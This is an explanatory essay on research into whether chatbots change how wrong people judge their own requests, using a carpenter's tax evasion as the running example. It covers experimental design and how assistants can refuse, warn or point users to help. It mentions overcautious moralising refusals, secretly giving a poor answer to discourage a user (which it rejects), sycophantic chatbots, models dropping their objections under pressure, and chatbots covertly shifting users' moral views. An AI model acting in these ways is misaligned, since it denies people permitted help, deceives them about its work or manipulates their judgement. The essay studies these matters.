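Salvi and colleagues used a simpler version of this, in which people could keep their book or take $1. Roughly a third kept the book, but almost everyone took the cash when a pilot study offered $2. The useful range of prices can evidently be narrow, so the tax experiment would need a pilot too. The share who kept their book didn't differ significantly between conditions, even though people chose sponsored books nearly three times as often when the chatbot promoted them.

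Ratings can't replace a measure of behaviour either. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots urge UK adults to sign real petitions. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on attitudes was almost unrelated to the effect on signing (a correlation of 0.05). Fifteen data points can't rule out a moderate correlation, but the result is reason enough to measure both ratings and behaviour.

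Three days later, participants would rate the request again and file. The delay matters because first reactions fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect on political opinions remained after a month.

### The main estimate

The main estimate is the change in perceived wrongness among people who used the chat, less the change among people who used search:

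Δ = (*A*chat − *B*chat) − (*A*search − *B*search).

*B* is a group's average rating before using the interface, and *A* is its average afterwards. A negative Δ means that the request came to seem less wrong with chat than with search. Here is an example with invented ratings.

| Neutral version (invented ratings) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 5.1 | 4.9 | −0.2 |
| Single composed answer | 5.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
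| Chat | 5.0 | 4.4 | −0.6 |

In this example, Δ is −0.6 − (−0.2) = −0.4. Search users' ratings also fell a little, perhaps because people got used to the idea or answered less carefully the second time. Subtracting their change removes any change the two groups share. Comparing only the later ratings would give −0.5, which wrongly includes the 0.1 difference between the groups at the start.

In this example, the change was 0.3 points larger with the composed answer than with search, and only 0.1 points larger with chat than with the composed answer. Most of the effect would therefore come from getting one answer instead of links, and little from the further turns.

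### How many people it would take

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

people. Here *d* is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the invented difference of 0.4 is a *d* of 0.2 and requires 392 people per group. A *d* of 0.1 requires 1,568, since halving the effect quadruples the sample.

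Small studies can easily miss effects like these. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much of a £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Those who had chatted with an AI gave £25.80 on average, those who had chatted with a person £28.30, and those without advice £30.40. None of the differences was significant, but with about 150 people per condition, the study could reliably detect only effects of about *d* = 0.32 or larger.

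The experiment by Costello and colleagues is the best guide to how much the effects of a chat and a composed answer are likely to differ. A single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a full dialogue on conspiracy beliefs. The gap was 0.19 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance even with about 350 people in each group.

The rating before the task reduces the number of people needed because it accounts for some of the variation between them. If its correlation *r* with the later rating is 0.6, comparing the groups' average changes multiplies the required sample by 2 − 2*r*, or 0.8, which reduces it from 392 to 314. Analysis of covariance, which predicts each later rating from the earlier one and then compares the groups, multiplies the original sample by 1 − *r*², or 0.64, which reduces it to 251.

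A correlation of 0.6 is a reasonable guess. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* (Walters, Jacques and colleagues, 2019) found an average correlation of 0.5 in 20 health trials, with lower values over longer gaps between assessments. The lottery experiment's figures imply a correlation of about 0.83 between what people first said they would give and what they gave minutes later.

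But Clifton, Birks and Clifton (2018) point out in *Comparing different ways of calculating sample size for two independent means* that the saving also depends on assumptions. One is that the correlation is the same in every group, which would fail if the chat changed some people's minds a lot and others' not at all. The researchers should therefore recruit more people than the formula gives.

Testing whether agreement has more influence in a chat than on a page of links takes far more people. This effect is an interaction, a difference between two differences, so its estimate combines the noise of four groups instead of two. Detecting a *d* of 0.2 takes 784 people per group, or 502 with the earlier rating. Interactions also tend to be smaller than main effects. According to *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), an interaction half as large as the main effect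 needs 16 times as many people in total. If 784 people in two groups are enough to detect the main effect, detecting that interaction would take 12,544 people in four groups.

A practical compromise would be 502 people in each of the ten groups, or 5,020 in all. With the earlier rating, that is enough to detect a *d* of about 0.14 between neutral chat and neutral search, and about 0.08 between the two interfaces averaged over all three stances. It is probably too few to detect an interaction much smaller than 0.2.

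Finding these people would be expensive. In the die-roll experiments, writers classed a quarter of their own instructions as requests to cheat. If the same share of players planned to hide income, the researchers would have to screen about 20,000 people. Costello and colleagues had a similar problem. They began their first experiment with 3,988 people and ended up with 1,290.

In their second experiment, 5.1% of people also dropped out of the dialogue, compared with 0.8% after the single message. If the people most annoyed by a challenging chatbot left early, the chatbot would look more persuasive than it was. The tax experiment could use their check, which counts everyone who leaves as unchanged.

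### What each result would mean

| Account | Wrongness of one's own request | Embarrassment | Payment needed and plans carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat makes the request seem less wrong | Falls more with neutral chat than with neutral search | Could go either way | Could go either way |
| Chat only reduces shame | Same for chat and search | Lower with chat | Same, or somewhat higher with chat |
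| Chat only strengthens commitment | Same for chat and search | Same for chat and search | Higher with chat |
| Only the content matters | Changes with the stance, by the same amount in every interface | Same for every interface | Changes with the stance, if at all |
| No effect | Same for every interface and stance | Same | Same |

The results could also be mixed. If agreement lowered perceived wrongness by 0.2 points on a page of links and by 0.8 in a chat, both the medium and the message would matter. The interaction would be the difference between those effects, 0.6 points.

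To conclude that the interface has no effect, the researchers would need to decide in advance which differences are too small to matter, say anything under 0.1 standard deviations, and then show that the whole margin of error lies within that range. A result that isn't significant wouldn't be enough on its own.

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* shows how this can go wrong. Its researchers treated differences of up to 0.05 in either direction as negligible, and their estimate was 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. They took this as support for "no difference" because the interval contained the whole negligible range, but to support that claim the interval must fall inside the negligible range. Theirs extended to 0.13, so their data were also compatible with a difference more than twice as large as any they had called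 negligible.

### What a game can't show

A wrong involving $1.40 is minor, and the results might not apply to one involving $6,000. Mild wrongs may be easier to talk people into or out of. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* used acts that people had rated near the middle of the scale, so that opinions could move both ways. An effect found in the game could therefore be close to the maximum. The researchers could vary the amount at stake to see whether the effect shrinks as the amount grows, but only within the range that an ethics committee would accept.

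The experimenters would also have to undo any influence on the participants. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had people talk to an agreeing chatbot about their own conflicts, then told them that its stance was part of the experiment and not a real judgement. After the tax game, the experimenters could tell participants the same and let them correct their declarations.

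The first rating might also change the judgement it is meant to measure. Costello and colleagues found that beliefs changed by about the same amount whether people gave their first rating before or after writing out their evidence. But all of their participants gave a first rating, so the result doesn't show what happens without one. The tax experiment could add two groups that skip the first rating, one using neutral search and one using neutral chat. If their later ratings matched everyone else's, the first rating probably didn't change people's judgements.

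### Letting people choose

Outside an experiment, the carpenter can pick the interface she finds more comfortable, or use both. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), an experiment on finding live events, people with only a chat did worse than people with ordinary filters, but people with both did about as well as those with filters alone. So results from a group that can only chat may not reliably show what happens when search is also available.

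A second arm of the experiment would therefore let people use search, chat or both. In the first arm, the researchers would also ask everyone which interface they prefer before assigning them one. Suppose chat lowered perceived wrongness by 0.6 points among people who prefer chat and had no effect on people who prefer search. If the two groups were the same size, the average effect would be 0.3 points, which would be wrong for both groups and would understate the effect on the people who actually use chatbots for such requests.

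Researchers could then use logs to check whether similar patterns appear in ordinary life. Some companies already run panels whose members agree to have their activity recorded. *Straight to the Product* (2026), a study of online shopping, used one such panel's de-identified records of browsing, searches and conversations with AI assistants. *The New Shape of Search* (2026) tracks how soon people turn to the web after their last message to an assistant.

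With records like these, researchers could check whether the same person asks for the same thing more openly in a chat than in a search box. To protect privacy, software on the person's device could classify requests and send back only counts. The logs wouldn't contain wrongness ratings, though panel members could agree to answer an occasional question. Also, people who know someone is recording their searches may make their worst ones elsewhere.

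## What assistants can do: refusing, warning and questioning

Until somebody runs that experiment, companies have to rely on weaker evidence when they decide how their chatbots should answer people like the carpenter. If she asks how to leave the $6,000 off her return, a chatbot could do several things, which act at different points between her question and a finished plan:

- refuse, so that she has to look elsewhere and knows that something was wrong with her request
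- warn her about the law and the penalties before she goes any further
- ask what she wants the information for, so that she has to put her purpose into words or make one up
- describe what evasion costs other people, which bears on how wrong she thinks it is
- point her to help with the bill she can't afford, such as a payment plan, which gives her an alternative before she commits herself.

### What developers ask of their models

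OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) sets out how the company's models should behave, and how they should respond depends a lot on whether the user reveals an illicit intention. If someone asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a one-metre radius, the model should give the answer (about 4.2 cubic metres) with a note about safety. If they say they need the number to work out how much explosive to buy, it should refuse. Anyone can look up the formula for a sphere, so the refusal keeps very little from the user. OpenAI's reason is that helping would be "an implicit endorsement of the illicit behavior", which is close to implied permission. For the same reason, the model shouldn't say it doesn't support the plan and then supply the number anyway.

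Under this rule, the assistant can answer the carpenter when she asks how auditors discover unreported cash. If she has just said that she wants to hide $6,000, it should refuse to answer the same question. Search engine users seldom state their intentions like that. But the rule also gives people a reason to hide their intentions. If she starts a new chat and leaves out her purpose, she will probably get her answer, and she can more easily deny what she is doing.

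When a model refuses, it may add neutral facts about the law and the consequences or gently suggest alternatives, but OpenAI doesn't want it to judge the user or shame them for asking. When the user's intention is unclear, the model should normally assume the best. That default dates back to the first draft of the Model Spec, which OpenAI published with *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). On moral questions such as euthanasia, the model should generally give the relevant background without taking a side, although it should say clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong.

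OpenAI also prefers giving partial help to refusing outright when it can. If a user wants an advert for a roommate that says "no white people", the model should write the advert, leave out the exclusion and explain why. In the carpenter's case, the model would similarly help with a return that includes the $6,000. OpenAI has since revised the document, but the summary of the August 2026 update in its *Model Release Notes* mentions no change to refusals.

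Anthropic has published a similar document for its model, Claude. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage that lets Claude decline without giving its reasons. If Claude does help, it should either do its best or make clear where it is holding back. Secretly giving the carpenter a poor answer would be a bad way to discourage her, because she would still think the chatbot had accepted her request. If it refused without explanation, she couldn't tell whether it had objected to her plan or just didn't handle tax questions.

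These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always comply. Anthropic warns in *Claude's constitution* that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the document's ideals. *SpecEval* (2025) attempts to measure how closely models follow their own developers' rules.

### How to word a refusal

When a chatbot refuses a request, it withholds its work, whether or not the refusal changes how the user judges the request. This matters most when the chatbot would otherwise produce something, such as a false invoice, and less when the user only wants facts they could easily find by searching. Whether a refusal also makes the request seem more wrong may depend on its wording.

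In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) borrow the concept of "face" from the study of politeness, where it means the public self-image that people want others to respect. Any refusal on moral grounds threatens face. The researchers expected people to prefer refusals whose threat to face matched the seriousness of the request.

Fifty-eight people watched videos of the robot Pepper teaching two people to play the board game Battleship. When one player leaves the room, the other asks Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent player's wallet for money. Pepper replies with a gentle question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or with a rebuke that calls the request wrong. Every participant saw all four combinations of request and reply.

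| Request | Gentle question | Rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| A hint about the game | About right | Much too harsh, and people liked the robot less |
| A look in the wallet | Not harsh enough, on weaker evidence | About right |

Only the rebuke over the hint clearly made people like the robot less, so Briggs and colleagues suggest that a robot should be gentle when it is unsure how serious a request is.

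The researchers also asked how serious the player's wrongdoing was and whether it would be permissible for the robot to comply. These ratings depended on the request and not on Pepper's reply. A rebuke made the request look no worse than a gentle question did, and if that holds for chatbots, there is little to gain from being stern with the carpenter. But both replies expressed disapproval, so the experiment can't show what happens when a robot helps or stays neutral. The participants were also onlookers, so the experiment didn't measure how people judge their own requests.

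Briggs and colleagues describe a series of earlier experiments in which people gave the orders themselves. A small robot finished building a red tower of drink cans, and participants then had to tell it to knock over several towers. When they came to the red one, the robot protested, and if they insisted, it showed signs of distress. It would give in after three repeated requests, but roughly a third to a half of participants stopped before then. The effect appeared again with a robot that didn't look human and with one that communicated in text, which makes it more relevant to chatbots. But participants may have stopped because they felt sorry for the robot or thought it wouldn't obey, even if they didn't think knocking over the cans was wrong.

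Studies of language models, including *Let Them Down Easy!*, have focused on what people think of the refusal. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises two other studies. In one, refusals on safety grounds lowered satisfaction when they didn't suit the context. In the other, very cautious refusals could frustrate people or make the system seem less open. None of these outcomes measures how people judge the request.

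A chatbot may also abandon a well-worded refusal later in the conversation. Deng and colleagues built simulated users from 298 conversations about ethically difficult situations, some of them involving serious crimes. Each simulated user became more heated over five stages, from mentioning the situation tentatively to dismissing any objection. The chatbots mostly stayed polite, but some moralised rigidly and others weakened their objections, and both failures became more common as the user grew more emotional. The simulated users had aims much like the carpenter's, such as reducing their guilt or getting approval, but they had no moral views that a chatbot could change.

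### The reThink trial

A much larger test of warnings took place on a search interface and involved far more serious requests than the carpenter's. In February 2021, the pornography site Pornhub began warning UK users who searched for terms associated with child sexual abuse material. The list now contains more than 28,000 terms, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink Chatbot evaluation*. In March 2022, the foundation, which works against such material online, added a chatbot called reThink. It gave prewritten replies, mostly through buttons, and directed people to Stop It Now, an anonymous support service run by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity.

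Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, followed the results until August 2023.

| What happened | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The warning and chatbot appeared | About 2.8 million | |
| A user asked for more information | 1,656 | 1 in 1,700 |
| A user clicked through to the support site | 490 | 1 in 5,700 |
| Someone called or messaged the helpline | 68 | 1 in 41,000 |

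The last figure is a minimum, because the helpline could count only people who mentioned the chatbot or a warning. Those 68 contacts came from 46 people.

Searches for banned terms also became less common after the operators added the chatbot. In July 2021, when users saw only the warning, about 101 in every 100,000 searches triggered it. A year later, with the chatbot running, the rate was 80, about a fifth lower. In July 2023, when the operators switched the chatbot off for about four weeks, the rate rose by about 9%, to 88.

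This pattern is encouraging, but it isn't a randomised comparison. It compares July in three different years, and the operators had changed the wording of the warning twice in the weeks before they switched the chatbot off. When the chatbot returned in August 2023, the rate of banned searches was not significantly different from the rate before the chatbot existed. This counts against the idea that the chatbot was keeping searches down, although it had been off for only four weeks. Those were the only weeks after the chatbot's launch when the warning appeared without it. The data also begin five months after the warning was introduced, so they can't be used to estimate how many people the warning itself deterred.

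Scanlan and colleagues report that almost 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning triggered only one, and suggest that many of these users then stopped. But some of these sessions would have had only one banned search even without the warning. The site also identified sessions by a browser cookie, so someone who came back in a private window would count as new. Other users may have taken their search to another website.

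The effect weakened with time. Requests for information fell faster than the number of times the chatbot appeared, most sharply after the first three months. The evaluators suspect that the same people kept seeing the same message, and their slides, *reThink Chatbot*, recommend changing the warning page from time to time. An assistant that ends every answer about tax with the same sentence about penalties would probably have the same problem.

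The Internet Watch Foundation says without qualification that the warning and chatbot reduced searches. The evaluators, Scanlan and colleagues, make the same claim when they discuss future work, but in their analysis of the data they write only that the project appears to have contributed, at least in part, to the reduction. The foundation calls the evaluation independent, but it commissioned the work.

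Nobody asked Pornhub's users how wrong they thought their searches were. The helpline's notes suggest mixed reactions. Some callers were terrified of going to jail or ending up on a watch list. Some expressed disgust at the idea of such a search and said they would never make one. Others were angry and wanted the helpline to remove the warning so they could carry on. Fear alone could account for some of the fall in searches.

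Warnings about a chatbot also may not work like warnings about an act. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues reported in 2026 that labels warning people about a sycophantic chatbot changed how they saw it but not how much it influenced them. The trial of AI summaries in search results gives some support for warning about the act itself, since a short summary of a food's harms made people less inclined to consume it. But those people were worried about their health rather than about doing something wrong.

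### Pointing to help

Very few people took up reThink's offer, but making it took almost no resources, and helping even a few people with such a serious problem may justify it. The share of new visitors to the charity's UK landing page who came from the chatbot stayed around 20%. The number of people using the helpline rose during the trial, but it had already been rising every year, so we can't attribute the increase to the chatbot.

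Some of the difficulties were practical. Chatbot use peaked at about 10 p.m., but the helpline closed by 9 p.m. About 80% of users clicked buttons and the rest typed. The evaluators read a sample of the typed conversations, and about half had gone badly. One person asked why they liked young girls. A counsellor could have started a conversation from that question, but the chatbot had only a fixed set of replies. Today's language models would handle typed questions far better. Scanlan and colleagues recommend connecting users directly to a human counsellor.

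Two clients haven't paid the carpenter, and she can't afford her full tax bill. A chatbot could address her reason for considering evasion by telling her how to ask for a payment plan. She might then drop the idea without changing her view of whether evasion is wrong.

### Asking about the purpose

OpenAI forbids its models to decide whether to refuse by asking about a user's intentions. In the bomb example, asking whether the user means to build one counts as a mistake. People can lie when asked, and those who do learn which cover story works. Asking also makes honest users explain themselves.

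The question could have the opposite effect on someone who answers honestly. In the delegation experiments, people cheated less when they had to spell out the cheating. The carpenter might likewise reconsider if she had to write "so that I can hide it". None of the experiments described here tested this.

The form of the question probably matters too. If the chatbot asks, "Do you want to report the cash or leave it out?", it presents the two as equally acceptable. The robot experiments suggest that such a question can imply permission unless a moral check comes first. Pepper's question, "Are you sure that you should be asking me?", expressed an objection instead. A chatbot can still ask for facts it needs to give lawful help, such as whether the carpenter has already filed.

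### Offering the other party's view

In the experiment on people's own conflicts, the disagreeing chatbot brought up the other person's point of view much more often than the agreeing one, which may partly explain why people who talked to it felt less in the right. But the researchers had also told the disagreeing chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as morally unacceptable, so it is unclear how much, if at all, bringing up the other person's point of view contributed.

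The experiments on moral wiggle room give another reason to expect an effect, because users can't avoid knowing the consequences of a request if the chatbot mentions them unasked. Telling the carpenter that "other taxpayers make up the difference" may not move her much, because she would be taking a tiny amount from each of a great many people. Mentioning the consequences should have more effect when a request concerns one person, such as a client she plans to overcharge.

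OpenAI doesn't want its models to steer users by emphasising some viewpoints and omitting others. But it also tells them not to withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, and to be open about the side effects of their advice. A sentence about who would lose out seems compatible with both rules, but a sustained attempt to make the carpenter feel guilty does not.

### What objecting can cost

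Most people who ask a suspicious question have an innocent reason. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot how auditors find unreported cash, and 50 of them plan to hide some. If the chatbot lectures everyone and deters one in five of the would-be evaders, it stops 10 people and lectures 950 who had done nothing wrong. That would be easy to justify for child abuse material but much harder for a few thousand dollars in tax, especially if annoyed users move to a more permissive chatbot. Even the reThink list caught ambiguous terms, and one user told the chatbot that they had searched for "child" by accident.

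Assistants can also moralise about harmless subjects. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. OpenAI considers it a mistake for the answer to dwell on euthanasia in shelters and on puppy mills, because this might alienate people with good reasons to choose a breeder.

Scolding could also discourage people who need help from asking for it. The interviewees who confided in chatbots about their mental health did so largely because they didn't feel judged, and they might stop if a chatbot scolded them. The same applies to someone who is troubled by what they want to do. OpenAI offers a useful model for answering a user who is thinking of joining the terrorist group ISIS. The chatbot should describe the group's atrocities and the legal consequences of joining, and suggest talking to someone the user trusts, without lecturing. This shows that a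 chatbot can discourage an act without condemning the person.

The most difficult objection concerns consent. A company that trains its chatbot to disapprove influences everyone who uses it, many more people than a friend who disapproves of the carpenter's plan. The participants in Hong Kong whose ratings a chatbot had secretly shifted gave no sign of noticing. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI writes that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if its models chose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society.

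This is a good argument against hidden persuasion and lectures on contested questions, but it is weaker against a plain objection to something the user already knows is illegal. The assistant can tell the carpenter that it won't help her evade tax without requiring her to adopt OpenAI's morality. If people take the lack of an objection as permission, silence would also influence her views, and she can at least argue with an open objection.

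### Which measures have the best evidence

The ranking below concerns perceived wrongness and runs from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| Measure | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disagree openly and give the other party's view | A randomised experiment in which 800 people judged their own conduct | No neutral group, and no way to separate the disagreement from the other party's view |
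| Refuse | Small randomised experiments with videos of robots | Onlookers gave the ratings, and the comparison was with a question or another objection |
| Warn | A fall in banned searches on Pornhub in the UK | No random assignment, and nobody measured moral judgement |
| Point to help | Counts of people who followed reThink's referrals | No comparison group, and it may work without changing anyone's judgement |
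| Ask about the purpose | Indirect evidence only | It may encourage cover stories |

If the aim is to change what people do, warnings rank higher, because the reThink data record what people searched for. Refusals also rank higher where the chatbot would have carried out the act itself. Pointing to help may be worth doing even with weak evidence, since it barely inconveniences honest users. If the carpenter had been asking out of curiosity, she would only have had to read an extra sentence about payment plans.
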